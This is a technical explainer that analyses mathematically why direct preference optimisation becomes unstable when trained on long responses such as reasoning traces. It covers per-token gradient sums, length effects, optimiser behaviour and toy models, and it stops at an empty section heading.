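# Why direct preference optimisation becomes unstable on long responses

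## How DPO scores a whole response

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt. A person or another model has judged one response in each pair better, and training raises its probability relative to the other's. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, proposed it as a substitute for reinforcement learning that is more stable and needs less computation. Developers adopted it quickly. Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen2 both used it, according to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024).

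The 2023 experiments applied DPO to short texts, namely continuations of film reviews, summaries of forum posts and single replies in a dialogue. Developers now also apply it to responses hundreds of times longer, where it has a weaker reputation for stability. One explanation starts from how DPO scores a response, which is by adding up one term for every token.

### Tokens, sums and the reference model

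A language model handles text in tokens, pieces that are often a short word or part of a longer one. Given a prompt and the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response, $T$ is the number of tokens in the response, $y_{<t}$ is the part of the response before token $t$, and $\pi$ is the model, which this literature calls a policy. A product of thousands of numbers below one is too small to work with, so programs take its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. If each token has probability one half, a response of 40 tokens has a log-probability of about −28, and one of 10,000 tokens has a log-probability of about −6,900.

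Preference training usually comes last. Developers first train the model to predict the next token in a large body of text, then use supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to teach it to reproduce good example responses. DPO starts from this SFT model and keeps a frozen copy in memory, called the reference model, as the baseline for measuring change. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues had no SFT model for their dialogue data, so they made one by fine-tuning a pretrained language model on the better response in each pair.

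The usual measure of distance between the two models is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The KL divergence is the average, over responses sampled from the trained model $\pi_\theta$, of the log of the trained model's probability divided by the reference model's. It is zero when the models are identical and grows as they become more different. For whole responses it is a sum of per-token divergences, so the same small change at every token gives a larger total on longer responses. A divergence of 0.001 per token adds up to 0.04 over 40 tokens and 10 over 10,000.

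### One loss in place of two training stages

Before DPO, the standard way to learn from comparisons was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train a reward model, a separate network that gives each response a number, so that the difference between two rewards predicts which response people chose. They then use reinforcement learning to raise the language model's expected reward, minus a penalty of β times its KL divergence from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the optimal policy for this objective has a known formula, which can be rearranged to give the reward for which any given policy is optimal. That reward is β times the log of the ratio between the policy's probability for the response and the reference model's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The extra term is impractical to compute because it involves every possible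 response, but it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. The language model can therefore take the place of the reward model, and a single classification loss, which trains it to tell the better response from the worse, replaces both stages. According to Xiao and colleagues, this reduces the number of models held in memory from four to two.

The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\, s_\theta(x, y_w) - \beta\, s_\theta(x, y_l)\big)\Big]$$

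in which $s_\theta$ is the log-ratio of a response, the log of its probability under the trained model minus the log of its probability under the reference model:

$$s_\theta(x, y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of pairs, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it, $y_w$ is the chosen (winning) response and $y_l$ is the rejected (losing) one. The subscript $\theta$ stands for the weights that training adjusts. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, which the loss uses as the probability that the chosen response wins.

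Each of the two terms inside the brackets is an implicit reward, the score that DPO gives one response:

$$\hat r_\theta(x, y) = \beta\, s_\theta(x, y)$$

The margin is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. At the first step, the trained model and the reference model are the same, so every implicit reward and every margin is zero, and every pair has a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. Response length affects the loss only after training starts to change the weights.

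The constant β comes from the RLHF objective, where a larger value holds the policy closer to the reference. In the DPO loss, β multiplies each response's log-ratio to give its score. To reach a margin of 5, the log-ratios of the two responses must differ by 5 when β is 1, and by 50 when β is 0.1, a common setting. A small β therefore lets the policy move far from the reference before the loss becomes small. The loss contains no separate KL penalty. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) write in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* that the constraint enters only implicitly, through the reference model.

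The equivalence with RLHF also comes with a condition. The implicit reward measures change from the reference model, so the chosen response can gain a lot of probability and still be less probable than the rejected one. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) shows that if the reference model favours the rejected response, in log-probability, by more than the true reward difference divided by β, even the optimal policy gives the rejected response the higher probability. Unequal lengths can easily cause this. Suppose the chosen response has 100 more tokens than the rejected one, and each extra token lowers its log-probability by 0.5. Its log-probability then starts 50 lower, and with β at 0.1 only a true reward difference above 5 would put it ahead, which corresponds to people choosing it more than 99 times in 100. Perhaps this is more a warning against comparing raw probabilities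 of texts of different lengths than a fault in DPO, but it does mean that a falling loss does not guarantee that the chosen response has become more probable than the rejected one.

### One label, one sum

Researchers call DPO a sequence-level method. An annotator marks which of two responses is better, but not where it is better. The derivation also treats each response as a whole. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a bandit problem, in which an agent makes a single choice, here the entire response, and receives a single reward.

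The score is nevertheless a sum. Because the log-probability of a response adds up over its tokens, so does the log-ratio, and the margin becomes

$$\beta \sum_{t=1}^{N} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{w,t} \mid x, y_{w,<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{w,t} \mid x, y_{w,<t})} \; - \; \beta \sum_{t=1}^{M} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{l,t} \mid x, y_{l,<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{l,t} \mid x, y_{l,<t})}$$

for a chosen response of $N$ tokens and a rejected one of $M$. Each sum is a summed log-ratio. The 2024 paper reaches the same loss by a second route, treating every token as a choice of its own, and argues that a DPO-trained model can to some extent assign credit to particular tokens. *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) makes use of the same decomposition to compute a reward for each token. But the training signal does not contain that detail. If a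 rejected proof of 8,000 tokens goes wrong at token 6,000, the 5,999 sound tokens before the error enter the rejected sum alongside it, and Xiao and colleagues give this as a reason why DPO does poorly on long chains of reasoning.

An ordinary reward model takes the whole response and outputs one number, rather than summing over tokens. Nothing in its form makes that number larger for a longer response, though it may well learn to favour long answers if its training data do. Lu, Li and colleagues therefore regard the built-in dependence on length as a drawback peculiar to DPO (*Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, 2024). But RLHF has some of this dependence too, because its KL penalty also adds up over tokens.

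### How long is long

*Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) gives token counts for two datasets also used in the 2023 experiments. In the Reddit summarisation data, chosen summaries average 38 tokens and rejected ones 35. In Anthropic's dialogue data, the averages are 80 and 76, with a wide spread.

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, so their responses, usually called traces, are much longer. In *Exploring the Potential of Offline RL for Reasoning in LLMs*, Tian, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained DeepDistill-32B on pairs whose chosen responses average about 25,100 characters and whose rejected responses average about 22,700. At three to four characters per token, that is roughly 5,500 to 8,500 tokens. Before any preference training, the model's own answers averaged about 1,070 tokens on an instruction-following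 test, 3,200 on hard general questions, and more than 10,000 on both competition mathematics and programming problems.

So the sum in the implicit reward has grown from about 40 terms to about 10,000. The difference in length between the chosen and rejected responses has grown too. On average, the chosen response is about 3 tokens longer in the summarisation data and about 2,500 characters longer in the reasoning data, a difference many times the length of an entire summary.

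### The claim in three links

The argument that long responses make DPO unstable has three steps. First, because the score is a sum over tokens, a long response can produce a very large and erratic gradient, the signal that sets the direction and size of each change to the weights. Second, these gradients move the trained model's output distribution far from the reference model's. This is policy divergence, usually measured by KL divergence. Third, the divergence leads to capability loss, a drop on benchmarks of abilities the model had before preference training.

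Each step in the argument can be true without the others. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) proves an upper bound on the size of DPO's gradient for a given prompt, and one factor of that bound depends on response length. This is consistent with the claim about large gradients, but an upper bound does not show that large gradients occur. *SynPO* (2025) reports that a model trained with DPO on detailed video captions first outperformed its SFT starting point, then fell below it as training continued. The model lost ability, but this result does not show whether response length contributed.

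Moving further from the reference model does not necessarily make a model worse. Park and colleagues compared models that wrote answers of similar average length, some trained with a high β and others with a low β and a length penalty. The low-β models had moved further from the reference in KL divergence, and the GPT-4 judge preferred their answers more often. Training is meant to move the model to some extent, so the argument holds only if long responses cause a harmful kind or amount of movement.

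"Divergence" can mean two things here. Policy divergence is a model's drift away from its reference model, but engineers also say that a run "diverged" when its loss or quality suddenly deteriorates, which is run collapse. A model can drift steadily from its reference for a whole run, and may lose some abilities as a result, while the loss falls smoothly. A run can also collapse for reasons unrelated to the reference model, such as a badly chosen learning rate. A smooth loss curve therefore rules out run collapse but not policy divergence.

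### Two effects of length

Length can disturb DPO in two ways that the literature often runs together.

The total-length effect is the growth of a pair's gradient and margin when both responses are long, even if they are equally long. Suppose training has raised the log-probability of every chosen token by 0.01 and lowered that of every rejected token by 0.01, with β at 0.1. For two summaries of 38 tokens the margin is 0.076, and the loss has barely moved, from 0.69 to 0.66. For two traces of 10,000 tokens the same change per token gives a margin of 20 and a loss of practically zero. The chosen summary is now about one and a half times as probable as before, the chosen trace about $10^{43}$ times. (A large margin does not by itself mean a large gradient, since the loss flattens out as the margin grows.)

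The length-gap effect is the distortion of the margin when one response of a pair is longer than the other. If training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.01 in a chosen response of 10,000 tokens and a rejected one of 5,000, the margin is 5 in favour of the longer response, even though the change per token is the same. The loss on that pair is then close to zero. Lu and colleagues describe how the margin overstates the quality of a chosen response that is longer than the rejected one and understates the quality of one that is shorter. However, the direction of the distortion depends on whether the probabilities have risen or fallen. If both responses have become less probable than under the reference model, the longer one accumulates more negative terms, which lowers its score. This case matters in practice because, as Xiao and colleagues note, the probability of chosen responses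 often falls during DPO training.

Most published work on length in DPO concerns the length-gap effect. This work began with the observation that models write longer answers after DPO, so both surveys file it under headings such as length exploitation and length bias. Lu and colleagues treat a pair of equal length as the fair case, in which the two rewards are comparable. That is reasonable if the concern is bias between the two responses. But equal length does not remove the total-length effect, which is at full strength when both traces are long and is the main basis for the claim about unstable gradients.

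Several kinds of evidence bear on the chain. Differentiating the loss shows, by algebra alone, how a pair's gradient depends on the number of tokens and on the margin. Theoretical analyses and toy models show where probability goes when training lowers a response's probability. Measurements during training track changes in gradient size, distance from the reference model and quality. Controlled comparisons keep the model and data fixed and change the loss, by correcting for length, reweighting tokens or limiting how strongly training lowers the rejected response's probability. Experiments on reasoning traces test DPO at the lengths where the total-length effect should be greatest. Reports from full post-training runs describe what developers changed in practice, though much else was changing in those runs too.

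## What the derivative of the loss says about length

We can partly determine whether long responses give DPO large and erratic gradients by deriving the gradient for a single preference pair. Response length enters this gradient in two places.

### From the loss to the gradient

Take one pair and write $m$ for its margin, so that its loss is $-\log \sigma(m)$. The derivative of this loss with respect to $m$ is $-\sigma(-m)$. The margin depends on the weights only through the trained model, because the frozen reference model contributes nothing but constants. The gradient of the margin is therefore β times the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability minus that of the rejected one's. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss is the product of the two results:

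$$\nabla_\theta \ell = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\Big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\Big]$$

Each training step moves against the gradient, which raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ weights each pair. It equals one half at the start, when every margin is zero. It falls towards 0 as the model comes to rank a pair correctly by a wide margin, and rises towards 1 if the model ranks the pair incorrectly by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues consider this weight important because without it the language model could degenerate.

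The derivatives of the DPO loss with respect to the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses are equal in size, because the factors β and $\sigma(-m)$ multiply both equally. Some analyses conclude that DPO pushes harder on the rejected response. *AdaDPO* (Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues, 2026) traces this conclusion to taking the derivative with respect to the probability instead of its logarithm. That derivative has the probability in its denominator, so it is larger for whichever response is less probable.

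Since each log-probability is a sum over tokens, so is its gradient, and the bracket becomes

$$\sum_{t=1}^{N} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{w,t} \mid x, y_{w,<t}) \; - \; \sum_{t=1}^{M} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{l,t} \mid x, y_{l,<t})$$

A longer response adds terms to this bracket. Length also affects the pair weight, because the margin inside the weight is a sum over the same tokens. The extra terms increase the bracket's maximum possible size, but a large positive margin can shrink the pair weight, and with it the whole product, to nearly zero.

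### One token's contribution

At each position the network outputs a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities by taking $p_j = e^{z_j} / \sum_k e^{z_k}$. The log-probability of the actual token $y$ is then $z_y - \log \sum_k e^{z_k}$. Its derivative is $1 - p_y$ with respect to the token's own logit, and $-p_j$ with respect to the logit of any other token $j$. The squared norm of this gradient is

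$$(1 - p_y)^2 + \sum_{j \neq y} p_j^2 \;\le\; 2\,(1 - p_y)^2$$

The inequality holds because the other probabilities add up to $1 - p_y$, and the squares of non-negative numbers never add up to more than the square of their sum. One token's gradient with respect to its logits therefore has a norm of at most $\sqrt{2}\,(1 - p_y)$, which never exceeds $\sqrt{2}$. The $\sqrt{2}$ limit applies to softmax classifiers in general, and *Ball Differential Privacy* (2026) uses it in a proof about protecting training data.

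The logarithm of a tiny probability is a large negative number, but its gradient with respect to the logits is bounded. A single token therefore cannot produce an enormous gradient at the logits, however improbable it is. If a long response has a huge gradient, it comes from adding the terms for many tokens.

The factor $1 - p_y$ also makes tokens contribute unequally. A token with probability 0.99 contributes at most 0.014, while one with probability 0.5 can contribute up to 0.71. In *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) derived upper and lower gradient bounds proportional to this factor for a reinforcement-learning loss. They also measured gradients over all the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model during training and found that their norms were roughly proportional to $1 - p_y$.

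The length of a response in tokens overstates its weight in training. Suppose 9,000 tokens of a 10,000-token trace have probability 0.99 and the other 1,000 have probability 0.5. Their gradient norms add up to at most about 830, while the crude bound of √2 per token gives 14,000. If the mix of high- and low-probability tokens is similar in short and long responses, this changes the constant but not how the total grows with length. But the mix can shift during training. A token in a rejected response whose probability falls from 0.99 to 0.5 contributes roughly fifty times as much as before.

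### Adding up in shared weights

The logits at different positions are separate numbers, but the same weights produce all of them, and it is in the weights that the tokens' gradients add together. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) proves a bound of this kind. If the gradient of every logit with respect to the weights has norm at most $B$, the gradient of one token's log-probability has norm at most $2B$, and that of a sequence of $H$ steps at most $2HB$. For a DPO pair the ceiling is then

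$$\|\nabla_\theta \ell\| \;\le\; 2B\,\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,(N + M)$$

which, for a given pair weight, is proportional to the combined length of the two responses.

A sum of vectors reaches such a ceiling only if all of them point the same way. For $L$ vectors of norm 1, whose average cosine with one another is $c$, the squared norm of the sum is

$$L + L(L-1)\,c$$

The sum of the gradients has norm $L$ when they are fully aligned ($c = 1$) and $\sqrt{L}$ when they are uncorrelated ($c = 0$). Lengthening a response from 200 to 10,000 tokens therefore multiplies the norm by 50 in the first case and by about 7 in the second.

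Even a very small correlation makes the norm grow almost as fast as in the aligned case. With an average cosine of 0.01, the norm is about 24 for 200 tokens and 1,005 for 10,000, a 41-fold increase. The second term of the formula dominates once $L$ is much larger than $1/c$, so slight agreement between tokens that hardly matters in a summary could account for most of the norm in a reasoning trace.

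*VL Norm* (2025), which studies reinforcement learning, assumes that the gradients of different tokens are uncorrelated. It derives that the variance of a response's gradient is proportional to its length $L$, so the typical deviation is proportional to $\sqrt{L}$. Measurements on one layer of a model agreed. But variance measures the spread around the average gradient. A component shared by most responses is part of that average and can still grow in proportion to $L$.

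The bracket in DPO's gradient subtracts the rejected response's gradient from the chosen response's, so a direction that all tokens share cancels when the two responses are equally long. The total reaches the ceiling only if the rejected tokens' gradients point opposite to the chosen tokens' gradients, so that subtracting them adds to the total. Two attempts at the same mathematics problem by the same model may well be too similar for their gradients to oppose each other in this way.

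### Identical openings cancel

The cancellation is exact for any opening tokens that the chosen and rejected responses share. Each of these tokens follows the same prompt and the same earlier text in both responses, so its gradient appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and its log-ratio drops out of the margin in the same way. Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe this in *TAB-PO* for structured records, where the two versions may differ in a single label. After the first difference, even identical punctuation follows different text, so its two gradients need not cancel.

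Therefore, only the length after the two responses diverge matters. The rejected proof in the earlier example has 8,000 tokens, with its error at token 6,000. If the chosen proof had the same first 5,999 tokens followed by a corrected ending, those shared tokens would cancel and only 2,001 would remain on the rejected side. Traces that a model samples independently usually diverge within a sentence or so, so almost nothing cancels.

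The probabilities of tokens in a shared opening can still change, because other tokens' gradients move the weights those probabilities depend on. In reinforcement learning, Yang and colleagues found that updating only tokens with probability below 0.25 changed the probabilities of high-probability tokens more than updating those tokens directly.

### A worked example

If both responses have $L$ tokens, each token's gradient has norm 1, and all the terms in the bracket point the same way once their signs are included, then the bracket has norm $2L$. With β = 0.1, the norm of the loss gradient is $2\beta L = 0.2L$ times the pair weight.

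At the first step the pair weight is one half, so the size is $\beta L$. With $\beta = 0.1$, this is 20 for responses of 200 tokens and 1,000 for responses of 10,000. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) mean this when they write in *SimPO* that longer sequences receive larger updates in DPO and dominate training.

Suppose a little training has raised the log-probability of each chosen token by 0.01 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) and lowered that of each rejected token by 0.01 nats in a correctly ranked pair, and has done the reverse in a misranked pair. The summed log-ratios of the two responses now differ by $0.02L$ in magnitude, so the margin is 0.4 or −0.4 for the short pair and 20 or −20 for the long one. A short pair has a weight of about 0.40 if it is correctly ranked and 0.60 if it is misranked. For a long pair, the corresponding weights are about two billionths and almost exactly 1.

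A loss that averages the log-ratio over each response's tokens needs a larger β, because averages are much smaller than sums. *Limite 1B* (2026), the technical report on a language model, uses a β of 5 with an averaged log-ratio, while Meng and colleagues recommend 2.0 to 2.5 for a related loss that has no reference model. With β at 5, the same drift gives a margin of 0.1 or −0.1 whatever the response's length.

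| Loss | At the start | After drift, ranked correctly | After drift, misranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed, β = 0.1, 200 tokens | 20 | 16 | 24 |
| Summed, β = 0.1, 10,000 tokens | 1,000 | 0.000004 | 2,000 |
| Averaged, β = 5, any length | 5 | 4.75 | 5.25 |

With the summed loss, the contribution of long pairs to the gradient is erratic rather than uniformly large. After a one per cent change in each token's probability, a long pair contributes either practically nothing or about a hundred times as much as a short one, depending on the direction of the change. Meng and colleagues' statement holds for all pairs at the first step and afterwards for pairs the model still ranks incorrectly, but not for long pairs it has learned to rank correctly.

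The example assumes that every token's log-ratio drifts in the same direction. Real log-ratios vary in sign from token to token, so the margin, too, may grow with $\sqrt{L}$ rather than $L$. Suppose the per-token log-ratios average zero, have a standard deviation of 0.1 and are uncorrelated. A typical margin is then about 0.2 for two responses of 200 tokens and 1.4 for two of 10,000. Weights for the long pairs would range from roughly 0.2 to 0.8, a moderate, fourfold variation. Saturation at 0 and 1 requires a consistent shift across thousands of tokens, but over 10,000 tokens that shift can be very small.

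The effect of length also depends on β. For two responses of equal length $L$, averaging with a β of 5 is identical to summing with a β of $5/L$, which is 0.025 for 200 tokens and 0.0005 for 10,000. If every response in a dataset were about equally long, a developer could remove the total-length effect by choosing a smaller β. The problem arises when a β that suits short responses is applied to long ones, or when a dataset mixes the two. Lengths can vary widely in structured data. Fodeh and colleagues, who have one dataset with outputs of 35 to 1,140 tokens, warn that without normalisation the longest outputs contribute more gradient simply because they contain more tokens.

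Chen and colleagues saw this accumulation in their own variant of DPO, which multiplies β on the chosen side by a ratio of probabilities, capped at 2. The ratio is the exponential of the difference between the two summed log-ratios. On long responses, small differences per token added up until the ratio kept hitting the cap, and training became less stable. At the drift in the worked example, the ratio would reach the cap after 35 tokens. They switched to averages for their main experiments. Ordinary DPO is less exposed because it passes the sum through a logistic function, which never exceeds 1, so their experience is evidence of how fast the sums grow but not of how ordinary DPO behaves.

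### When the lengths differ

If the two responses have different lengths, the margin splits neatly into two parts. Let $a_w$ and $a_l$ be the average log-ratio per token of the chosen and rejected responses, and let $\bar L$ be the average of their lengths $N$ and $M$. Then

$$m = \beta\left[\bar L\,(a_w - a_l) \;+\; \frac{N - M}{2}\,(a_w + a_l)\right]$$

The first term is the difference per token multiplied by length, which gives the total-length effect. The second term is the length-gap effect, which is zero when the responses are equally long or when the chosen tokens have gained as much as the rejected ones have lost.

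In the earlier pair, the chosen response has 10,000 tokens and the rejected one has 5,000. When every token's log-probability rises by 0.01, the margin is 5 and comes entirely from the second term, although the model has learned nothing about which response is better. The pair weight is then 0.0067, and the gradient has size 10 in the units of the worked example, out of a possible 1,500. If every token's log-probability had instead fallen by 0.01, the model would also have learned nothing about which response is better, but the margin would be −5 and the gradient would have size 1,490.

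Lu and colleagues instead conclude from the same sums that the overestimated reward of a longer chosen response also increases its contribution to the gradient, and so teaches the model to be verbose. Their claim holds for the bracket, which has more terms when a response is longer, but the pair weight has the opposite effect because it shrinks as the margin grows. At the start, the example's pair of 10,000 and 5,000 tokens has a gradient one and a half times as large as that of a pair of two 5,000-token responses. If all the tokens then gain log-probability at the same rate, the two gradients are equal once each token has gained 0.0014 nats. After that, the pair with the longer chosen response has the smaller gradient.

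The bracket may give a better argument for their conclusion. Suppose that every token's gradient contains the same small component, perhaps a direction that makes continuing more likely than stopping. Subtraction cancels this component when the two responses have equal length, but otherwise leaves $N - M$ copies of it, which is 5,000 here. The update then makes longer responses more likely from the first step, however the pair weight changes later. Experiments would have to show whether real gradients contain such a component.

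Averaging, as in *Limite 1B*, removes the second term of the split and the factor $\bar L$ from the first. Lu and colleagues' two corrections, including their method SamPO, remove the second term on average but keep a factor of length in the first. They address bias between the two responses, but a pair of long traces can still saturate.

### What clipping and Adam leave over

A gradient with norm 1,000 need not produce a step fifty times as large as one with norm 20, because standard training code usually clips gradients and then passes them to an optimiser, most often Adam or a close relative. If the norm of a batch's gradient exceeds a threshold, often 1, clipping scales the gradient down to that threshold without changing its direction.

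Clipping limits the length of the step but doesn't change the relative contribution of each pair. For example, a batch might contain 31 short pairs, each with a gradient of size 20, and one misranked long pair with a gradient of size 2,000. If the short pairs' gradients all point the same way, they add up to 620. If the long pair's gradient is at right angles to them, it largely determines the direction of the step. After clipping, the step is no longer than usual, but progress in the direction the short pairs favour is only 30 per cent of what it would have been without the long pair. The percentage is even lower if the short pairs' gradients point in different directions.

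Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. Making every gradient in a run fifty times larger makes both the numerator and the denominator fifty times larger, so the steps stay almost the same. A run in which every pair has a gradient of 1,000 therefore moves the weights about as fast as one in which every pair has a gradient of 20. Large gradients alone don't explain why long responses are unstable. The influence of long pairs relative to short ones in a batch can still matter, as can variation in the gradient from step to step.

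Adam reduces the variation between steps but does not remove it. Suppose gradients have long had a steady size of 1, and then one of size 100 arrives. With the usual decay rates of 0.9 and 0.999 for the two running averages, the spike moves the weights about as far as 30 ordinary steps would, spread over the next few dozen updates. It also inflates the running average of squared gradients, so ordinary gradients afterwards produce steps only 30 per cent of their former size, and recovery takes well over a thousand steps. Preference training is often shorter than that. Chen and colleagues trained for one pass over 59,876 pairs in batches of 128, which is about 470 steps, so a single early spike could slow learning for the rest of such a run.

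How often spikes occur depends on how many long pairs the model still misranks. If it misranks 30 per cent of them, almost every batch of 64 long pairs contains between 10 and 30 misranked pairs, and the total gradient varies only moderately from step to step. If it misranks 2 per cent, a typical batch contains one or two and about a quarter of batches contain none, so large gradients alternate with very small ones. The variation should therefore become more abrupt as the model improves, which could be checked in a training log. Clipping would remove much of the effect on the weights, because it scales every gradient above the threshold to the same norm before Adam uses it.

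### How far a pair keeps pushing

The pair weight is also relevant to the second link, the claim that large gradients move the model far from its reference. A pair has little further effect on training once its weight falls below 1 per cent, at a margin of 4.6. With β at 0.1, the summed log-ratios of the two responses must differ by 46 nats to reach that margin, whatever their length. That is a difference of 0.23 nats per token for two responses of 200 tokens, but only 0.0046 for two of 10,000 tokens.

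Under the summed loss, the gradient from a long pair that the model can learn to rank becomes negligible after a very slight change per token. Under the averaged loss with β at 5, the gradient becomes negligible only when the difference reaches 0.92 nats per token, whatever the length, which is 200 times as far for the long pair. On this point the algebra counts against the claim, because summing limits how far the model changes per token on long pairs that it ranks correctly, and averaging allows it to change more.

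The model cannot get some pairs right, because they have the wrong label or conflict with the rest of the data. Their weight stays near 1, so a long pair keeps producing a gradient near its maximum throughout training. If the summed loss does drive models away from the reference, these persistent errors seem the most likely source. The number of such pairs and how closely their tokens' gradients align depend on the dataset and the model, so they cannot be derived mathematically.

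The margin also does not determine policy divergence, because KL divergence is an average over responses that the trained model writes, while the margin concerns two fixed responses from the dataset. The gradient describes how a very small step affects those two responses, but the same step also changes the model's behaviour on every other prompt, because all prompts share the same weights. Any loss of ability in arithmetic or programming would result from these wider changes, and the formula does not include its size.

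## Theory and toy models of where the probability goes

DPO lowers the probability of rejected responses, and often of chosen ones too. The probabilities of all responses add up to 1, so other responses must gain what these lose. A large update does harm if the gains go to bad responses. The theory of how this happens comes mostly from simplified models. Its best-known explanation of large updates relies on the wrong gradient.

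### The exploding 1/π

A common explanation for DPO's instability is that its gradient contains one divided by the probability of the rejected response, so it explodes as training drives that probability towards zero. Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, give the derivation. Write $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$ for the trained model's probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. Then

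$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \pi^-} = \frac{\beta\,\sigma(-m)}{\pi^-}, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \pi^+} = -\frac{\beta\,\sigma(-m)}{\pi^+}$$

As the rejected response's probability $\pi^-$ approaches zero, the pair weight $\sigma(-m)$ shrinks only in proportion to $(\pi^-)^\beta$. With β below 1, the derivative of the loss with respect to $\pi^-$ therefore grows without limit, while the derivative with respect to the chosen response's probability approaches zero. Yan and colleagues conclude that DPO gradually stops promoting the chosen response and only suppresses the rejected one.

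The reply is in the appendix of the same paper. Training does not adjust the probability of a response directly. It adjusts weights, which act on probabilities through the logits. For the logit of one token in the rejected response, with probability $p_t$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_t} = \frac{\beta\,\sigma(-m)}{\pi^-} \times \frac{\pi^-}{p_t} \times p_t(1-p_t) = \beta\,\sigma(-m)\,(1-p_t)$$

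The second factor is the derivative of the response's probability with respect to this token's probability, and the third comes from the softmax. Both small denominators cancel, which leaves the bounded expression from the previous section. The chosen response has the same expression with the opposite sign. Yan and colleagues accept that token-level gradients from the two responses stay on the same scale, and that DPO may not be numerically unstable for a single token, but argue that the problems return once many tokens combine into a response. They may be right, but this is a different argument because it doesn't involve a gradient that tends to infinity.

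The factor 1/π does not determine the size of the update. If it did, every DPO run would fail at its first step, because 1/π is already huge before training begins, for both chosen and rejected responses. A response of 40 tokens, each with probability one half, has a probability of about $10^{-12}$, and one of 10,000 such tokens has a probability of about $10^{-3010}$.

Yan and colleagues also derive a limit that seems to depend on length for SimPO, the loss that averages over tokens and has no reference model. They prove that the derivative with respect to $\pi^-$ goes to infinity if β is smaller than the number of tokens in the rejected response, and to zero if β is larger. At the recommended β of 2.0 to 2.5, it goes to infinity for every rejected response of three or more tokens. But $\pi^-$ is again the probability of a whole response. SimPO's per-token gradient with respect to the logits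 is bounded, and dividing by length makes it smaller for longer responses.

The reply does not remove the asymmetry that a log-probability can fall without limit but cannot rise above zero. With β at 0.1, a margin of 4.6 requires the two summed log-ratios to differ by 46 nats. A chosen response consisting of one token with probability one half can contribute at most 0.69 nats, and one of 40 such tokens at most 28, so the rest has to come from lowering the log-probability of the rejected response. A chosen response of 10,000 such tokens can contribute up to 6,900 nats, so it could supply all 46 with less than 1 per cent of its possible increase. In this respect, DPO has less need to lower the probability of the rejected response when responses are long.

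### A toy model with ten responses

Yan and colleagues name three effects, the "3D" of their title: a drastic drop in the likelihood of rejected responses, degradation into response suppression, and dispersion of probability onto unseen responses. To show these effects, they built a toy model with four prompts and ten responses. A small three-layer network takes a prompt and outputs a probability for each response. Four of the responses are chosen, four are rejected, and two never appear in the preference data. Before DPO, the chosen and rejected responses each have a probability of 0.12.

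Over 500 passes through the data, the chosen responses first gained probability and the rejected ones lost it, as intended. Later the chosen responses also lost probability, and the two unseen responses gained it. In further runs, Yan and colleagues gave some responses a starting probability of 0.02 to imitate off-policy data, which comes from a source other than the model being trained. The effects were mildest when the chosen and rejected responses both started at 0.12 to imitate on-policy data, which is sampled from the model itself. In that case, the best response reached a probability of about 0.6.

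The toy model shows that the probability of the chosen response can fall even with correct labels and a simple network. It cannot show how large this effect is in a language model. A typical DPO run uses each pair only a few times, whereas the toy model trains on the same few pairs for 500 passes. Yan and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest thinking of each toy response as a token, since tokens recur often in real training. This is reasonable, but it means that the length of a toy response can't be varied.

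They then trained two language models, Baichuan2-13B and Baichuan2-33B, on mathematics problems with the same four combinations of on-policy and off-policy responses. GPT-4 marked the answers, and the 13B model earned full marks on 32.2 per cent of problems before DPO, 37.1 per cent after fully on-policy training and 26.8 per cent after fully off-policy training. For the 33B model, the figures were 44.5, 47.5 and 46.6 per cent, so even fully off-policy training helped a little.

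Yan and colleagues attribute the advantage of on-policy data to a slower fall in the likelihood of the rejected responses, which did fall most slowly with that data. Their other results fit the toy model less well. The average log-probability per token of the chosen responses fell in the fully on-policy runs, which produced the best models, and rose in all the others. Among the other three runs of the 13B model, the one in which the likelihood of the rejected responses fell furthest scored highest. In these experiments, a fall in the likelihood of either the chosen or the rejected responses was therefore not a reliable sign of damage to the model.

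### When the chosen response falls too

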